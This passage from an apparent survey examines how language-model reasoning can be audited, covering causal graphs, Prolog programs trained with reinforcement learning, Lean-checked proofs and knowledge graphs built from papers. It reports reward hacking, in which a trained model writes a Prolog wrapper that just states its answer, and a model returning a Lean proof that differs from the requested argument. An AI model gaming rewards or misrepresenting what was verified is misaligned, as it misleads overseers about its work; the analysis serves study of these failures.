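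The confidence formula also behaves oddly when all the paths agree. The fraction is then 1 whatever the weights are, so a single path scores 0.69 whether its weight is 0.61 or 0.99. Two agreeing paths score 1.10, so the score can't be a probability. It depends on how many paths there are and how evenly they split, but not on how strong the evidence is overall.

A more basic limitation is that the weights measure how plausible an effect is, not how large it is. Every edge in the alarm puzzle is certain, so the two paths would each have a weight of 1. The totals would cancel and the graph confidence would be zero, even though the husband's action raises the chance of ringing by ten percentage points. Lan and colleagues don't claim to estimate such effects. They warn that the system performs no formal causal identification and that users should treat its outputs in areas such as healthcare as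 supporting signals.

### Accuracy on three tests

Lan and colleagues tested Causal-Audit on three sets of two-choice questions, using three fairly small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared it with direct answering and with three reasoning prompts: chain of thought, Tree-of-Thought (which generates alternative lines of reasoning and picks between them) and Graph-of-Thought (which splits a problem into parts and merges the results).

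| Test | Model | Direct answer | Best reasoning prompt | Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 200 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 59.5% | 67.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 46.0% | 74.5% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 42.5% | 60.5% | 81.5% |
| WIQA, 212 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 51.4% | 67.9% |
| | Mistral-7B | 31.1% | 41.5% | 65.1% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 44.3% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| CauseNet-derived, 100 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
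| | Mistral-7B | 72.0% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 66.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% |

Causal-Audit beat the best alternative in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 28.5 percentage points. The smallest leads are a difference of two questions. The scores are also the best of several attempts, which inflates the results of any method whose answers vary between attempts.

Two of the tests suit the system particularly well. One is *WIQA*, a set of "what if" questions about processes such as beach erosion. To build it, Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers draw signed graphs for 379 paragraphs, then derived the correct answers by multiplying the signs along a path, the same rule Causal-Audit applies. But they also had five more people check each test question, and kept the 88% on which a majority agreed. Lan and colleagues removed the paragraphs, so a model has to rebuild the mechanism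 from memory.

Lan and colleagues also used the product rule to label questions built from CauseNet, a graph of more than 11 million causal claims taken from the web. Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020) estimate in *CauseNet* that 83% of the relations were extracted correctly, meaning that a web page makes the claim, whether or not it is true. Every edge in CauseNet has the same relation, "may cause", with no plus or minus sign. Lan and colleagues treat a missing sign as a plus, which would make every answer "more", yet half of their 100 answers are "less". They don't explain where the minus signs came from.

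Some of the WIQA baselines may have been given a harder test than Causal-Audit. Mistral-7B scored 38% with chain of thought on a two-choice test, where guessing would get about 50%. That score and the five others for the three reasoning prompts on Llama and Mistral match, to two decimal places, figures that Li and colleagues published in 2025. Li and colleagues' questions had a third option, "no effect", which was never correct because they had left out the questions it answered. If Lan and colleagues reused those figures, the baseline models had an extra wrong option to choose from. The same doubt applies to Causal-Audit's leads of 12.3 points on Llama and 20.3 on Mistral over Li and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes a model to write a causal graph before answering. Llama's direct-answer score doesn't appear in the 2025 results, so Causal-Audit's 11.8-point lead over it is probably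 more reliable.

Part of the gain may also come from reading negations in the question correctly. Negations appear in 47.5% of the medical questions, 10.4% of the WIQA questions and none of the CauseNet-derived ones. Causal-Audit's average lead over the best alternative shrinks in the same order, from 16.8 points to 13.2 and then 5.3. Its extraction stage handles negation explicitly, unlike the baseline prompts. Three tests are too few to establish the cause, but one could test it by keeping the extraction stage, removing the graph and measuring how much accuracy remains.

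Lan and colleagues report no experiment of that kind. Their only ablation varies the search depth, the number of proposals per concept and the maximum path length. On WIQA with Llama, the twelve combinations scored between 62.3% and 67.9%, all above the direct answer. The headline result is the best of these twelve scores, which average 65.1%, so it benefits from selection. Li and colleagues ran a more informative ablation of their own system by training on questions and answers without the graphs and written reasoning. Accuracy on CLADDER fell from 95.3% to 87.3% for Llama and from 92.8% to 67.6% for Mistral. Because they removed both together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

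Causal-Audit also uses far more computation than its baselines. At the standard settings, growing the graph can take 7 rounds of proposals and 21 comparisons with the target, before any auditing. Lan and colleagues accept this in exchange for reliability, but the extra computation could itself explain some of the gains. *GraphEvoResearcher* (2026) attributes the gains of its own graph-based method to a second pass over the question, not to the graph. A fair control would let the baseline answer many times and take a majority vote. In Li and colleagues' results, sampling several chains of thought and taking the most consistent answer raised WIQA accuracy by less than three points on Llama and Mistral, which suggests that repetition alone wouldn't close the gap.

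### What the audit establishes

Lan and colleagues illustrate the audit with a question about Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The intervention is that a patient has noticed no new fatigue, discomfort or muscle aches, and the correct answer is that Chagas disease becomes less likely. Chain of thought gave the wrong answer, on the grounds that early infection can cause no symptoms. Causal-Audit used three paths to reach the correct answer.

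| Path from "no new symptoms" | Path sign | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases overall health, which increases Chagas probability | − | Both edges |
| Increases risk factors, which increase Chagas probability | + | First edge |
| Increases risk factors, which increase infection probability, which decreases Chagas probability | − | First and last edges |

Feeling well doesn't mean that a patient's health is worse, and better health doesn't make Chagas disease more likely. These two errors cancel when the signs are multiplied, so the path still has the right sign. Two errors also cancel in the last path, while the path with only one false edge has the wrong sign. Yet the edges that the audit kept had confidences of about 0.9 to 1.0.

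A deeper problem with the question is that a symptom is evidence of a disease, not a cause of it, so a correct causal graph built outward from the symptom would have no path to the disease. The medical questions come from *DDXPlus* (2022), a set of synthetic patients generated with a medical knowledge base. Lan and colleagues labelled the questions by whether a disease was more common among patients with a given finding, and they acknowledge that the labels are stand-ins for causal effects. Some findings are facts from a patient's history and could be real causes, but for symptoms, the system can reach the right answer through the graph only by adding a false edge.

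The audit let these errors through because the same language model proposes the edges and grades them. If it wrongly proposes that symptom-free patients have more risk factors, it will probably repeat the error when checking that edge. Lan and colleagues argue that judging a single edge is a narrower task than answering the whole question, and they instruct the model to reject any edge it is unsure of. That should catch careless proposals, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently. (Their published prompt for this step requests only "true" or "false", so the source of a confidence of 0.9 is also unclear.) If a paper backed each edge, the audit could check the edge against evidence from outside the model.

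Adding up paths doesn't remove the problem either. Lan and colleagues combine several paths so that the answer doesn't depend on one chain, which makes sense if the paths fail independently. But in the Chagas example, two of the three paths share the false edge about risk factors. Suppose three positive paths, each with a weight of 0.72, start with the same false edge, while a single sound path with a weight of 0.9 supports the opposite conclusion. The false belief has a total weight of 2.16 against 0.9, and the graph confidence is 0.66, higher than in the battery example. Counting distinct first edges or distinct sources would be a better measure of support.

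Even so, the explicit paths have an advantage over the chain of thought, because a reader with some medical knowledge can point to the wrong edge. The calculation is harder to check. The reported confidence for the Chagas answer is 0.85, but edge confidences between 0.9 and 1.0 would give at most about 0.56 without bridge edges. A bridge penalty on the positive path could explain the difference.

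The answer does not always come from the graph. When the graph confidence is at or below τ, the system uses the model's own verdict, even if it contradicts the graph. If the search finds no path, the confidence is zero and the model answers without the graph. Lan and colleagues defend this as a way to handle weak or conflicting evidence, and the model does receive the audited paths before giving its verdict. But for these questions, the model's verdict can override the rule for computing an answer from the graph. The accuracy figures therefore combine answers computed from the graph with answers generated by the model, and Lan and colleagues report neither the value of τ nor the share of answers that came from the model's verdict.

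## Programs and formal proofs as the intermediate step

Causal-Audit computes an answer from its graph, but the language model's own verdict can still replace it. Other systems remove that possibility. The model writes a program, a separate engine runs it, and the user receives whatever the engine returns. If G is the program and E is the engine, the answer is

A = E(G)

The original question T no longer appears, so the model can't skip the program and answer directly. Agreement, sufficiency and dependence therefore follow from the design. (This holds only if the user gets the engine's output as it stands. A model that reads the output and then writes the answer itself can ignore it.)

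The model still has to write G, though, and it can get G wrong. Writing G is called formalisation, which means translating a problem from words into a language that an engine can execute or check. The engine can't compare G with the question, because it never receives the question.

### A correct run of the wrong problem

Suppose a battery holds 200 milliamp-hours (mAh) and loses 10% of its remaining capacity each month. How much capacity does it have after three months? A model might write this Prolog program:

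```
capacity(200).
monthly_loss(10).
months(3).
left(C) :- capacity(S), monthly_loss(L), months(N),
           C is S - N * S * L / 100.
?- left(C).
```

The engine returns 140, which is wrong. The three facts match the question, the syntax is valid and the arithmetic is right, but the rule subtracts 10% of the original capacity, or 20 mAh, every month. The battery in the question loses 10% of its remaining capacity each month, going from 200 mAh to 180, 162 and then 145.8.

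Rerunning the program gives 140 every time, so an auditor can find the error only by comparing the rule with the word "remaining" in the question. That takes a minute here, but much longer with forty rules and unfamiliar chemistry. Still, the error is in one line, and correcting that line corrects the answer.

### Teaching a small model to write Prolog

Mellgren and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write such programs for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An existing version of the set supplied a reference Prolog program for each problem. When they ran all 7,473 reference programs, 15 results differed from the published answers, and in 14 of those cases the published answer was wrong.

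They tried four prompts, each of which asked for written reasoning followed by Prolog:

- SP-Base gave a minimal template.
- SP-Struct asked for step-by-step reasoning and a fixed code layout.
- SP-Declare required the model to store every number in the problem as a named fact, such as `days(5)`.
- SP-Reflect told the model to review its reasoning before writing the code.

They combined these with three sets of rewards. Suite 1 gave two points if the program returned the correct number, one if it returned a wrong number and half a point if it attempted an answer but returned no number, plus smaller amounts for Prolog syntax and layout. Suite 2 added a reward for resembling the reference program. Suite 3 also rewarded helper facts, rules and arithmetic constraints, and cut the structure reward by 80% if the program simply stated a number as its result. During training, Suite 3's weight on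 correctness rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and its weight on structure rose from 0.15 to 0.25.

The trained models then ran their programs in four ways. In single-try, the model wrote one program. In multiple-try, it wrote up to 20 and stopped at the first that returned a number, even if the number was wrong. In the other two modes, the model could call Prolog while it worked and revise its program after a failure. One of these modes continued the same conversation, while the other could discard it and start again.

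SP-Struct with suite 1 and multiple tries had the best accuracy, 89.87%, but only 1.60% of its programs were structurally valid, defined here as having at least one predicate besides the final one and at least one arithmetic constraint. The table gives the multiple-try results on 375 validation problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy, suite 1 | Valid structure, suite 1 | Accuracy, suite 3 | Valid structure, suite 3 |
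|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Base | 85.33% | 0.27% | 82.93% | 0.00% |
| SP-Struct | 89.87% | 1.60% | 83.73% | 89.60% |
| SP-Declare | 66.93% | 94.67% | 62.40% | 90.40% |
| SP-Reflect | 88.53% | 1.33% | 87.73% | 91.47% |

Rewarding structure lowered accuracy with SP-Struct by about six percentage points, or 23 problems. With SP-Reflect, the model solved three fewer problems, which could easily be chance. Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. This trade-off is real for some prompts, but the SP-Reflect result suggests that a good prompt can avoid most of it. The loss also depends on the number of tries. With a single try, accuracy fell from 85.33% to 64.27% with SP-Struct, but only from 74.40% to 72.00% with SP-Reflect.

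The paper incorrectly credits suite 3 with raising structural validity under SP-Declare from 49.60% to 94.67%. Its table lists both numbers under suite 1, the lower one for a single try and the higher one for multiple tries, so retries explain the rise. Accuracy also rose, from 34.40% to 66.93%, rather than falling. With multiple tries, SP-Declare scored about four points lower on both measures in suite 3 than in suite 1.

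### Prolog as a wrapper

One of the published outputs shows how a model can be so accurate with almost no structure. Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the rest today and a third of what then remains tomorrow. The model worked through this in seven numbered sentences of English, concluded that 10 cakes were left, and wrote a program whose only rule was

```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
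```

The engine confirmed that C is 10. The program passes both tests, because it is enough to produce the answer and editing the 10 would change the answer. But all the reasoning is in the prose, which no engine checked.

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Suite 1 was meant to encourage symbolic reasoning but mostly checked the final number. If a full program and a wrapper both return 10, they earn the same correctness reward, and the wrapper also earns points for Prolog syntax because it has the expected opening line and final rule. A full program has more places where an error can occur, so wrappers probably scored higher on average and training reinforced them.

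The prompts may also have encouraged wrappers. SP-Base's template ends with a rule that sets X equal to the "final numeric answer", which is close to an instruction to write one. That would explain why even suite 3 produced no valid structure with SP-Base. By contrast, models trained to imitate the reference programs wrote structurally valid programs 66.13% of the time with SP-Struct and multiple tries, but their accuracy was only 65.07%.

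Structural validity is a weak test. A program with one unused fact and the constraint {C = 10} would count as valid, and so would the faulty battery program if it used Prolog's constraint notation. The error analysis suggests that such mistakes are common. In the two SP-Declare runs that Mellgren and colleagues examined, 31% and 36% of problems ended in a wrong answer, usually because of faulty reasoning rather than malformed code. Retrying can replace a program that crashes, but the search stops once a program returns a number, even a wrong one.

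The 89.87% is also the best validation score among many combinations. On the official GSM8K test, the same configuration reached 80.21% after training on all the problems. It reached 53.60% on science multiple-choice questions, but the program only had to return the position of the chosen option, so this score is weak evidence of how well the model can encode science in Prolog. The model is also small, at 3 billion parameters, and stronger models may benefit less. Mellgren and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding Prolog raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 57.1% to 80.4%, but GPT-4's only from 92.0% to 95.2%.

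### An engine that decides and a model that translates

A person can also check each piece of the formalisation before the engine uses it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that works this way for arguments with exceptions. The tool uses strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which normally hold but can fail.

For the battery additive, one defeasible rule might be "if the additive stabilises the surface, it normally slows capacity loss". A second could add an exception, "if the additive uses up lithium, the first rule normally doesn't apply". Given only that the additive stabilises the surface, the engine derives the conclusion that it slows capacity loss. If someone adds the fact that the additive uses up lithium, the engine withdraws that conclusion.

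The engine builds every argument it can from the facts and rules and works out which arguments attack which. It accepts the arguments that nothing attacks and rejects those that an accepted argument attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats this process until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments are undecided. The largest built-in example, an American lawsuit over who owned a baseball, has 77 arguments and 24 attacks, and the engine recalculates it in milliseconds.

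The language model takes no part in that calculation. It answers questions about the case and turns a user's plain-English request into a proposed fact or rule. A program rejects malformed proposals, and another call to a language model checks for mismatches between the request and the formal version. The user then sees the proposal both as a sentence and in formal notation, and it takes effect only when they apply it. Templates rather than the model translate formal rules back into English, so what the user reads matches what the engine will use.

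However, the templates depend on a glossary that gives each symbol a meaning, and the model drafts the entry for any new symbol. The engine would calculate the same way if "uses_lithium" had the description "is blue". Bowers and colleagues also acknowledge that the same request can produce different formalisations on different runs. One run might reuse an existing proposition, while another might introduce a new one that no other rule mentions. User confirmation should catch many of these problems, but Bowers and colleagues report no trial of how often it does.

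### What a Lean check covers

Mathematics has the strictest version of this arrangement. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A language model can write the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel will reject any invalid step.

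Checking a formal proof is only as useful as the statement being proved. The Xena project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other one, and whether the proof is valid. Computers can answer the last three, but somebody who understands the mathematics has to answer the first.

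The post uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the difficulty. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

In that case, people would discover the mistake when they couldn't prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. According to the Xena post, Lean code accompanied 290 of the results, and in around 38 of these the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since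 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, so only readers who assumed that accompanying Lean code meant Lean had checked the main result would be misled.

Even reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully.

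A similar problem arises when people put a checked theorem back into words. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. After the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argued that the result establishes a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes that form unless other techniques establish further properties. Rerunning the proof can't settle this objection because it concerns what the theorem means.

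### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case for matching words to code, even though its proof was enormous. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

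*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier as part of its authors' work on Mathlib. Experts had also vetted the statement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities isolated it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

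The remaining checks covered the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, which several checkers written in different programming languages accepted. Lean's kernel has had bugs in the past, but independent checkers are unlikely to share one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. We therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the evidence is stronger than for most theorems that human referees have accepted.

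Having a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is different from understanding why it is true. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he describes the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Two days after the release, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understood the proof yet.

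People began working on that at once. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help him write and post a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions but doesn't prove any of them outright. On 25 November, a 76,000-line version of the formal proof appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too. Cutting more than 99% of the lines left mathematicians far less to study, though it didn't make the theorem more certain.

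The proof therefore separates verification from legibility, though people usually want both from an audit. Every step is open to inspection and a computer has checked them all, so the proof is about as well verified as an argument can be. The original version was barely legible. For a theorem, that doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the computer's check doesn't depend on whether people can follow the proof. But mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere also need an explanation.

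### When the prose and the proof differ

An explanation written beside a formal proof may not describe that proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a flawed proof in Lean. The proof was for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but it wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written argument was sound.

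Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a major result. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, in a paper and in Lean, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5, and it reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean check can't show that the paper is right, but they don't say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

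In the cake problem, the prose contained the reasoning and the code only repeated the result. Here the code contains a complete argument, but the prose may give a different one. In both cases, a reader has to read the code to know what the engine verified. A person or another program could compare the prose and the code line by line, as Bastounis and colleagues did for parts of the Navier–Stokes paper. But they also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation for every mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

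### Premises that come from measurements

A proof checker such as Lean cannot by itself establish that an additive stabilises an electrode. Lean can start from axioms because mathematicians agree on them in advance and a theorem concerns only what follows from them. A chemist's premises are measurements, which have errors, and approximations, which hold only under some conditions. A checker can verify that a conclusion follows from these premises, but researchers have to establish the premises in a laboratory.

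Mathematical proof and experimental evidence support a theory in different ways, and neither can replace the other. For example, Hindustan Times notes that many physicists already considered Yang–Mills theory sound because its predictions match real-world data, whether or not anyone could prove that it exists mathematically.

Later discoveries don't invalidate a proved theorem, but they can overturn the battery conclusion, for example if the additive turns out to use up lithium. ABDA-NL's defeasible rules handle such exceptions better than Lean's logic does, but only after someone has found and entered them.

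Measurement can expose a bad formalisation, but not always. Suppose a laboratory finds that the battery loses 10% of its remaining capacity a month, give or take one percentage point. After three months, the correct rule predicts between 141.0 and 150.7 mAh, and the faulty program predicts 140 mAh. A measurement of 141 mAh would fit the correct rule but differ from the faulty program's prediction by only 1 mAh, so it would hardly distinguish the two. After ten months, the correct rule predicts about 70 mAh at a 10% loss and the faulty program predicts zero, so a single measurement would be enough.

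## Graphs taken from databases and papers

Most laboratory results reach a language model through papers or databases compiled from papers. A system can turn these sources into a graph before anyone asks a question and store the evidence for each edge, so an auditor can look it up. A graph the model writes from memory has no such evidence. How useful the evidence is depends on what the system stores and how accurately it reads the source.

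### What stands behind an edge

In *An Interaction Language Model*, Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full record of how they built their graph of molecular diffusion, the spreading of molecules through a material. They split papers into paragraphs, searched these for 782 listed phenomena such as porosity and adsorption, and had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick out statements that one phenomenon leads to another. Only 145 of the 983 papers they collected contributed to the graph's 635 edges.

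For each edge from u to v, the graph stores up to three source paragraphs word for word, and two numbers. Support is the number of papers that yielded the edge. Confidence is a sum of scores between 0 and 1, one for each paragraph, in which the model rated its own reading. The system combines them:

weight(u, v) = support(u, v) + confidence(u, v)

p(u → v) = weight(u, v) / total weight of all edges leaving u

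The edge from temperature gradient to diffusion has a support of 12 and a weight of 23.6, so its confidence is 11.6. Its p is 0.432, the highest of the 15 edges leaving temperature gradient. The edge from diffusion to mass transfer has a support of 5 and a weight of 10.3. Its p is lower, at 0.116, but is still the highest of the 40 edges leaving diffusion.

A reader can use the stored paragraph to check that a paper makes the claim, but not that the claim is true. A support of 12 can include papers that repeat a result from the others, so it may represent fewer than twelve independent confirmations. Confidence is a model's estimate of how accurately it extracted the claim from the paper.

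The number p is an edge's share of the evidence leaving u. It is the easiest of the numbers to misread because Ganguly and colleagues call it a transition probability, although they warn that it is neither a physical rate nor a causal probability. Half of the phenomena have only one outgoing edge, and such an edge has a p of 1 even if it rests on a single paragraph. The system looks for the path with the smallest sum of −log p, to which the single-paragraph edge adds 0 and the twelve-paper edge adds 0.84. The path it selects can therefore be one of the worst supported. The total weight along a path, which the system also reports, is a better guide to support, although it grows with path length.

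### Errors in reading papers

An edge that cites a paper is reliable only if it was extracted correctly. *EmpiriGraph-Psy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the graphs that models extracted from 210 psychology abstracts with graphs drawn by three trained annotators. Models were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted edges that are correct) with recall (the share of correct edges that the model found). The best setup used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 in five steps, from listing the variables to rechecking each edge. Its average F1 was 0.74, only slightly below the agreement between human annotators. The scoring is a little generous, because it pairs the nodes of the two graphs in whichever way makes the most edges match. When Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of these pairs by hand, 87 referred to the same variable.

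The accuracy of extracted graphs varies by field. *Agents-K1* (Cao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extracted graphs from 2.46 million full papers and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to grade a sample of 100 papers per field. In computer science, 93% of the extracted relations were right, and the extraction found 87% of the relations it should have. In materials science, the figures were 77% and 71%. In *MedKGent* (2025), GPT-4.1 rated 85% of 83,438 triples from medical abstracts as valid, and DeepSeek-v3 rated 88% as valid. Both models' ratings agreed closely with those of human experts.

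Errors of this size matter more on longer paths. If each edge has an 87% chance of being extracted correctly and errors are independent, a three-hop path has a 66% chance of containing no errors, and a five-hop path has a 50% chance.

The largest graph has the lowest error rate. In *Large Knowledge Model*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe about 1.4 billion claims that a language model extracted from papers across the sciences. They audited 3,904 items from 100 papers and found that 0.97% contained something the paper didn't support, such as a correct number attached to the wrong object or a reversed direction. This rate isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out omissions, and because experts reviewed only the items that a language model had flagged, so errors the model missed weren't counted. Even at 0.97%, the full graph would contain about 14 million claims with unsupported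 content.

### Lost conditions and wrong papers

Suppose a paper reports that the battery additive stabilises the electrode surface below 40 °C. The triple "additive, stabilises, electrode surface" records a real finding but has no place for the temperature, so it could mislead someone designing a battery for a hot climate. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) warns that models oversimplify conditional relations in particular, and Zhao and colleagues found that relations in which one variable changes the effect of another were among the hardest to extract.

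Zhao and colleagues record such a condition with two more edges, which here would run from temperature to the additive and from temperature to the surface. These edges show that temperature matters, but not that the limit is 40 °C or whether the additive works above or below it. Cao and colleagues use rules for relations that penalise numerical results as too short-lived to keep, so a threshold could be left out deliberately.

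Zhao and colleagues also label each edge as validated, null or hypothesised. Without that label, a graph can present an idea that researchers tested and rejected as if it were their finding.

The Large Knowledge Model stores claims as complete sentences, which leave more room for conditions than triples do. It links them to the experimental settings, the reasoning steps and any weak points in the argument. For the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, one stored weak point is that the translation results come from single runs. An auditor would want this information, which a triple would not show.

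A claim can be extracted correctly, with all its conditions, from a paper that is wrong. The practical defence is to look for contrary evidence. Huang and colleagues tested this on SciFact-Open, a benchmark of 279 scientific claims, and allowed each system 50 papers per claim. Their system found 68% of the known contradicting evidence, compared with 47% for the benchmark's own search system. But it found no relevant evidence for 15% of the claims, compared with 10% for the benchmark's system. Human annotators had labelled only 460 of the 1,125 claim–paper pairs, so language models helped decide what counted as evidence.

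### When the graph lacks an edge

Ganguly and colleagues' system does not answer when it has no evidence. A user names a starting phenomenon and an end point, and the system looks for a path between them in the graph. If the search fails, a small sequence model proposes a chain, and a program checks every step against the graph. For example, the graph has no direct edge from higher pressure to diffusion, but the system connects them through compression and porosity, and one to three papers support each step.

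Asked how a surface reaction leads to adsorption (molecules sticking to a surface), the system found no path in the graph and refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.7, working without the graph, answered in four steps that the reaction uses up molecules at the surface, which creates a concentration gradient, which draws in more molecules, which then adsorb. Ganguly and colleagues count this as a reversal of cause and effect, because in the standard Langmuir–Hinshelwood mechanism molecules adsorb first and react afterwards.

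The chain isn't absurd, though, because using up adsorbed molecules in a continuing reaction does make room for new ones. The refusal means only that the graph built from 145 papers contains no such path, and the graph is too sparse to tell false links from unrecorded ones.

Ganguly and colleagues wrote 31 questions whose end points had no supported path between them. The unaided model answered all 31. The graph system refused 26, and it refused 29 when Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the plausibility of its chains. Ganguly and colleagues say the structure of the graph guarantees refusal, which seems inconsistent with the five questions the system answered without the judge. The judge also rejected some chains that the papers supported, which reduced the number of accepted chains from 34 to 29 on 36 questions that the graph could answer.

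Refusal also made the system miss some easy questions. On 39 questions with unfamiliar terms, it behaved correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the unaided model. It recognised only one of 14 synonyms, failing to recognise even "apparent viscosity" for viscosity. It failed all eight questions about phenomena absent from its sequence model's training data, although the graph contained a direct edge to the answer each time.

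The method in *GIVE* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the graph instead. The language model selects relevant facts, infers what they suggest about the question and writes an answer. According to the *GIVE* conference slides, the method groups related concepts and identifies relations that could hold between two groups. If a graph has nothing on our additive but records that two chemically similar additives stabilise electrode surfaces, the model could infer that ours probably does too.

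GIVE can make even a very incomplete graph useful. He et al. used graphs of 135 to more than 840,000 nodes, and in the best case accuracy rose from 43.5% to 88.2%. In some scientific tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo with GIVE outperformed GPT-4 without it. Both are old models, and stronger ones may already contain much of the information GIVE supplies. However, no paper supports the inferred edge. Similar molecules can behave very differently, and our additive might attack the surface that similar molecules protect.

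A system that refuses to answer when its graph lacks evidence is useful to a doctor checking for a known drug interaction, who needs to know that the evidence is missing. It is much less useful to a chemist looking for new hypotheses, since every new hypothesis needs an edge that no paper contains. A system could serve both by marking each inferred edge as a guess and listing the facts behind it.

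### Which path to follow

A graph often contains many paths between two concepts, and the choice of path affects how much of it appears in the written answer. In *SciNets*, Dubey (2026) built a small graph for each question from at most ten papers, selected paths in different ways and had a language model turn them into explanations. The table gives averages for 14 questions in machine learning, biology and climate science.

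| Method | Chain length in the graph | Chain length in the text | Average loss | Explanations with no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 3.21 | 3.07 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Several dissimilar paths | 5.14 | 3.14 | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Random walks | 5.00 | 0.93 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Retrieved text, no graph | 5.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

The shortest paths almost always survived, but Dubey notes that they tend to restate what a field already accepts. Dissimilar paths were longer and often vanished. Each seems to have been either lost entirely or kept at full length. The 42.9% is six questions out of 14, and if those six contributed nothing to the average, the other eight had chains averaging about 5.5, which is as long as the original paths.

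Dubey interprets the missing chains as abstention, meaning that the model declined to invent a connection. The model might instead have failed to write the chain, and the figures don't distinguish the two cases. The last row is even harder to interpret, because a method with no graph has no path that could go missing, and Dubey doesn't explain where its chain length of 5.00 comes from. The method's total failure is probably a result of how it was measured.

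Dubey calls the surviving chains "grounded", but the test measures only whether an explanation agrees with its path, so an explanation can pass even if the path's edges are false. Dubey deliberately did not measure correctness, arguing that nobody can know the right answer to many questions of this kind.

### Is it the graph or the search?

Cao and colleagues measured correctness by testing Agents-K1 on FrontierScience-Research, a set of research-level questions on which answers earn marks for recovering key claims, evidence and reasoning steps.

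| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 alone | 0.0% | 18.8% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini-3 with Agents-K1 | 13.8% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 9.0% | 33.7% | 32.8% | 25.2% |
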